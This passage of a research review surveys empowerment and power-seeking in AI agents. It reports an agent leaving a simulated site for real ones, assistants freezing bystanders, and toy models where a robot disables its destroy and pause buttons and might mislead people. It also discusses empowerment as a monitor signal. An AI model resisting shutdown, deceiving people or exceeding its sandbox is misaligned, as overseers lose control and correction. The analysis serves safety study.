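His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every future available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions would favour going there. A defender who accepts this must also accept that there is an easy way to make agents harmless, which is to give them a Dreamland. If the defender replies instead that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, then counting states is a poor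 way to predict what agents will do.

Thorstad also questions the rearranged rewards. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that the number of other values it might have had matters only if training could easily have produced them. He compares the agent to a person who helps an old lady across the street. That person could commit many crimes instead, but the number of possible crimes does not make any of them likely. This seems his most serious objection, because the theorem does not model training. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, likewise calls the assumed distribution over rewards the known weak point of these theorems.

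Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, also finds that agents may tend to preserve their options. But he argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

Christian Tarsney offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. He does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and says it is unclear how hard it will be to remove unwanted tendencies through training. The disagreement is therefore largely about what goals training produces and what opportunities agents will have, and the theorem cannot determine either.

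The 2014 study cannot settle them either. Its agents had no goal besides empowerment, so they show what can happen when seeking options is the objective, but provide no evidence that agents with other goals would come to seek options. Thorstad's point about rearranged rewards does not apply to them, because their objective is known. Dreamland, however, might work rather well on them, because they would have a reason to go in if they could sense enough different states there within their horizon.

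The two quantities are still related. Oberman treats both as numerical measures of the same basic ordering, in which one state gives an agent at least as much power as another if it offers every future the other does. The measures can disagree when each state offers some futures that the other lacks.

### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures empowerment in agents that browse websites and use tools. These agents follow instructions to complete a task and are not built to maximise their empowerment. The researchers estimate it afterwards from records of what the agents did.

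Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment, which depends on the actions an agent tends to choose. They convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, because two different sentences can describe the same situation and counting outcomes would therefore fail. They then train one network to score how well a later observation fits the current one, and how much better it fits when the network is also given the agent's action. The average improvement is the estimate. In two text games where they could also calculate the true values directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values (1 would be a perfect match in order).

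They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. In three of its four areas, agents with higher empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, online shopping, empowerment and reward had no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

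The result most relevant to safety comes from a modified shop-administration site where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, but this approximation can. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which give no access by themselves.

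Song and colleagues suggest that such a jump could alert a monitor when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody has listed such events in advance. That is plausible, but a difference between averages doesn't measure how many logins a monitor would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. Logging in was also part of the job in this test, so the jump marked a gain in access, not misconduct.

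Two other results show how the signal can mislead. On WebArena's Reddit tasks, the model Qwen performed badly but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the simulated site for real ones. Empowerment was a poor guide to success there, though a safety monitor should detect an agent leaving the site. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. Their actions affected what they saw next but controlled almost nothing that mattered to the task.

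## Is it safer to make an agent increase people's empowerment?

A robot that maximises only its own empowerment has no reason to protect anyone else's. Salge's answer to this worry was to make the robot count other people's empowerment as well. In the 2017 paper, Salge and Polani used Asimov's Three Laws (a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself) as a statement of what they were aiming for. They did not want a robot to interpret the laws themselves, because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They looked instead for quantities that a robot could calculate:

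- **Robot empowerment**, max I(S_robot; A_robot), is the measure from the earlier experiments. It makes the robot preserve itself.
- **Human empowerment**, max I(S_human; A_human), is the same measure for a person's actions and senses. The robot chooses its own actions so as to keep the person's value high.
- **Human-to-robot transfer empowerment**, max I(S_robot; A_human), measures how much the person's actions can influence what the robot senses. It is meant to keep the robot responsive.

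### A laser and a ring

In the simulation of human empowerment, a laser bars a person's way. The beam doesn't affect the robot, which can block it with its body. Salge and Polani mapped the person's empowerment for every position of the robot. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then get past, and low when the robot stood right next to the person and got in the way. When the robot was far from the person, its position made no difference.

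Blocking the beam helped only when the person was close enough to pass, so a robot following this map would leave the laser alone until somebody came near it. Unlike the 2014 agents, which rebuilt their worlds to suit their own bodies, this robot would remove an obstacle that affects only someone else.

Human empowerment gives the robot no reason to stay near a person it is neither helping nor hindering, so it might drift away, whereas transfer empowerment gives it a reason to stay. Salge and Polani returned to the robot that shuts down within a certain distance of a person. The robot's own empowerment falls near the edge of that zone, but transfer empowerment rises there, in a ring around the person, which draws the robot towards someone who can stop it. Transfer empowerment is higher in the ring because the person can step towards the robot or away from it to decide whether it can keep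 moving, and this affects the robot's later position.

The ring lies exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to drop, because control over a shared variable is limited. If the person determines the robot's position, the robot can't. Salge and Polani therefore usually prefer influence to run from human to robot, since the opposite direction would reward the robot for taking control away from the person. They also point out that some influence depends on how the other party reacts. A robot can make its own reactions more dependable but not a person's, and people should not have to make their reactions more dependable for the robot's benefit.

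In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was then high almost everywhere in the person's line of sight, and a person could learn to steer such a robot with gestures. But a high score requires only that the robot react consistently. A robot that always went left when the person pointed right would score as well as one that went right. The measure also doesn't specifically protect an off switch. Disabling the shutdown mechanism would remove the ring, but a robot that copied the person's movements could make up for the lost influence.

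### A companion that feared the player

The idea had its main early test in a computer game. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, described a companion for the player of a simple dungeon game (an NPC is a non-player character). The companion looked two steps ahead and chose the action with the highest expected value of

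0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

They found these weights by experiment. The transfer term ran from companion to player, the direction that Salge and Polani later argued against, but it kept the companion close. Without it, the companion would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, because the corridor reduced its own options.

The companion also shot enemies that threatened the player. When enemies threatened both of them, it first got itself out of danger and let the player, who had more health, take minor damage. That violates the order of Asimov's laws, but Salge and Polani think a player might reasonably accept it in order to keep the companion.

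Salge described two faults in the companion's behavior in a November 2017 interview with Quanta Magazine, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*. One was that the companion stayed out of the player's line of fire until the designers added what Salge called a "trust assumption", that the player would never kill it.

The companion also occasionally shot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine of them without losing any options within two steps, so shooting and not shooting had the same value. Including health in the player's simulated senses didn't help, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes a person can bring about, not on how good they are. The designers solved the problem by making lost health limit what the player could do. Salge said a companion that looked much further ahead could also have detected that spare health was useful. Another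 fix made the companion give somewhat more weight to the player's empowerment than to its own.

These repairs were sensible, but each came after someone saw the companion misbehave and recognised why. The evidence that the companion behaved well is also qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues built scenarios for particular duties and described what the companion did in them.

The same calculation can be used to reduce a person's empowerment. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) created hostile game characters that minimised the player's empowerment. CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, a European Commission summary of the project, describes a character that killed the player if it could and otherwise pushed them or blocked their way. The summary adds that this behaviour would be dangerous in a real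 robot.

### What Salge and Polani left open

Salge and Polani do not claim that their three quantities are a complete ethics for robots. They consider the horizon, or how far ahead the robot looks, a critical limitation. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might keep someone from falling into a pit, but it would assign no value to a restriction, such as an environmental law, that reduces people's options now and protects them later.

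The robot also has to recognise who is a person and model what that person can do and sense. Which human sensors its designers include in the model determines which abilities the robot protects. The 2017 simulations counted only the person's position, so the robot protected only freedom of movement.

How to weight the three quantities is another open problem. If the robot always put human empowerment first, it would almost never consider the other two, because some action nearly always improves human empowerment slightly. A weighted sum avoids this, but the weights may be arbitrary. Salge and Polani conjecture, but did not test, that human empowerment alone would be enough over a long horizon, because people can do more in future with a robot that keeps working and responds reliably.

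Salge's public comments on AI risk were similarly cautious. In the 2017 interview, Salge was "a bit on the fence" about runaway AI and unsure how likely it was to happen soon. Job losses, automated decisions and the loss of privacy and democracy seemed more pressing to Salge, who does not appear to have commented publicly on runaway AI since then. In the same interview, Salge contrasted empowerment with mere protection and cited Asimov's robots, which end up putting people in safe containers. A robot that maintained people's influence on the world would have a reason not to do that.

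### Helping one person at another's expense

The 2017 proposal involves one robot and one person, and Yang and colleagues added a bystander. Their test worlds are 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walk towards a goal. Whoever reaches a goal gets a point and a new goal elsewhere. An assistant trained by trial and error can move the boxes.

In one version, the assistant's reward at each step was the user's effective empowerment, estimated from how much the user's next action affected the user's position three steps later. In the other, the assistant worked out the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The bystander's empowerment was not part of either reward. Yang and colleagues measured it after training and compared it with the bystander's empowerment alongside an assistant that acted at random:

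disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Both terms are totals over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. A positive result means the trained assistant disempowered the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened, out of 100 per row.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising user's empowerment | Pursuing user's goal |
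|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in several ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and could not pull them back, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. Elsewhere, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so did not help the user.

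The assistant that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do so, because its calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random.

The 96% is striking, but the other rates are harder to interpret because the definition counts any drop, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could score around 50% by chance, so the empowerment objective's rates of 27% to 56% don't show that bystanders usually did worse than with a random assistant. Leaving someone in a corner counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, that bystander might not have lost any empowerment.

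As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried this in 110 other layouts, where a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Rewarding the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned significantly less.

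They used equal weights and acknowledge that nothing determines which weights are right. The assistant must also know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that covers everyone from the start. They revised it in August 2026 (Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*). They replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person could attain. A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might want. The robot does not try to guess which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how people would act if they had each one, including their mistakes. In the 2026 version, a person's power is

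I = log₂ (sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ)

C(g) is the chance that the person would attain goal g, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay, the result is log₂ k, as with empowerment without noise.

The measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone chooses which of two coins to toss, and all four faces are different. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the result reveals which coin the person chose. The new measure gives log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits, because the person cannot reliably get any particular face.

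To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least power:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

A larger ξ gives the least powerful people more protection. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, so that no gain to one person can make up for taking away another's last choice between two options. For example, if two people have 1 bit each, P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, P stays below 0 however much the other gains.

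But this protection can fail when enough other people gain empowerment. With three people at 1 bit each, the robot could take away one person's last choice and still raise P by giving each of the others more than four options. In general, according to the 2026 paper, the loss outweighs any gains to k others who started with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the gains of a thousand others would require a ξ of about 10.

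A further formula adds up power over time and gives higher scores to futures in which power is steady and certain. The robot picks actions with higher scores more often but does not always pick the highest. Heitzig and Potham chose this "soft" maximisation because their measure probably leaves out some aspects of power, and fully maximising it could damage those aspects.

There is little evidence from simulation. In the 2025 paper, a robot shared a grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The task is similar to the laser barrier example, but it takes more steps, and the robot had to learn them. The experiment did not include a second person or an off switch.

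Heitzig and Potham derived other behaviour mathematically in toy models. In one, a person orders the robot to do A or B, which is irreversible, but makes a mistake 10% of the time. The robot may ask for confirmation before it acts, but each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. By the 2026 formula, the person's discounted chance of getting the right result is about 0.89 with no confirmation, 0.96 with one and slightly less with two, so the robot would most likely ask once. The 2025 version left out the delay in the final, successful round and arrived at two confirmations. The robot eventually obeys, because the person could not attain either goal if it never carried out their orders. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, since that measure does not account for human error.

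In another toy model, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. For most values of the model's parameters, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or believes that its help adds too much to their power. The more useful the robot thinks it is, the more likely it is to disable the pause button too. Salge and Polani had conjectured that self-preservation would follow from human empowerment over a long horizon. In this model, it does follow from a related measure, and the robot preserves itself by preventing people from switching it off.

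Heitzig and Potham did not formally analyse their remaining predictions, which are conjectures. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to be reluctant to give people the means to harm themselves or others. They think it might also give people false beliefs about one another. If everyone in a group would do better by cooperating but accurate beliefs would stop them, the robot could increase their power by misleading them. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand.

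Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. But they are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power as the formula measures it. That is a weak defence, because the formula may leave out what makes deception or a disabled pause button objectionable. The robot also calculates this total using its own model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model. They call for independent attempts to make the approach fail, and for tests with real people.
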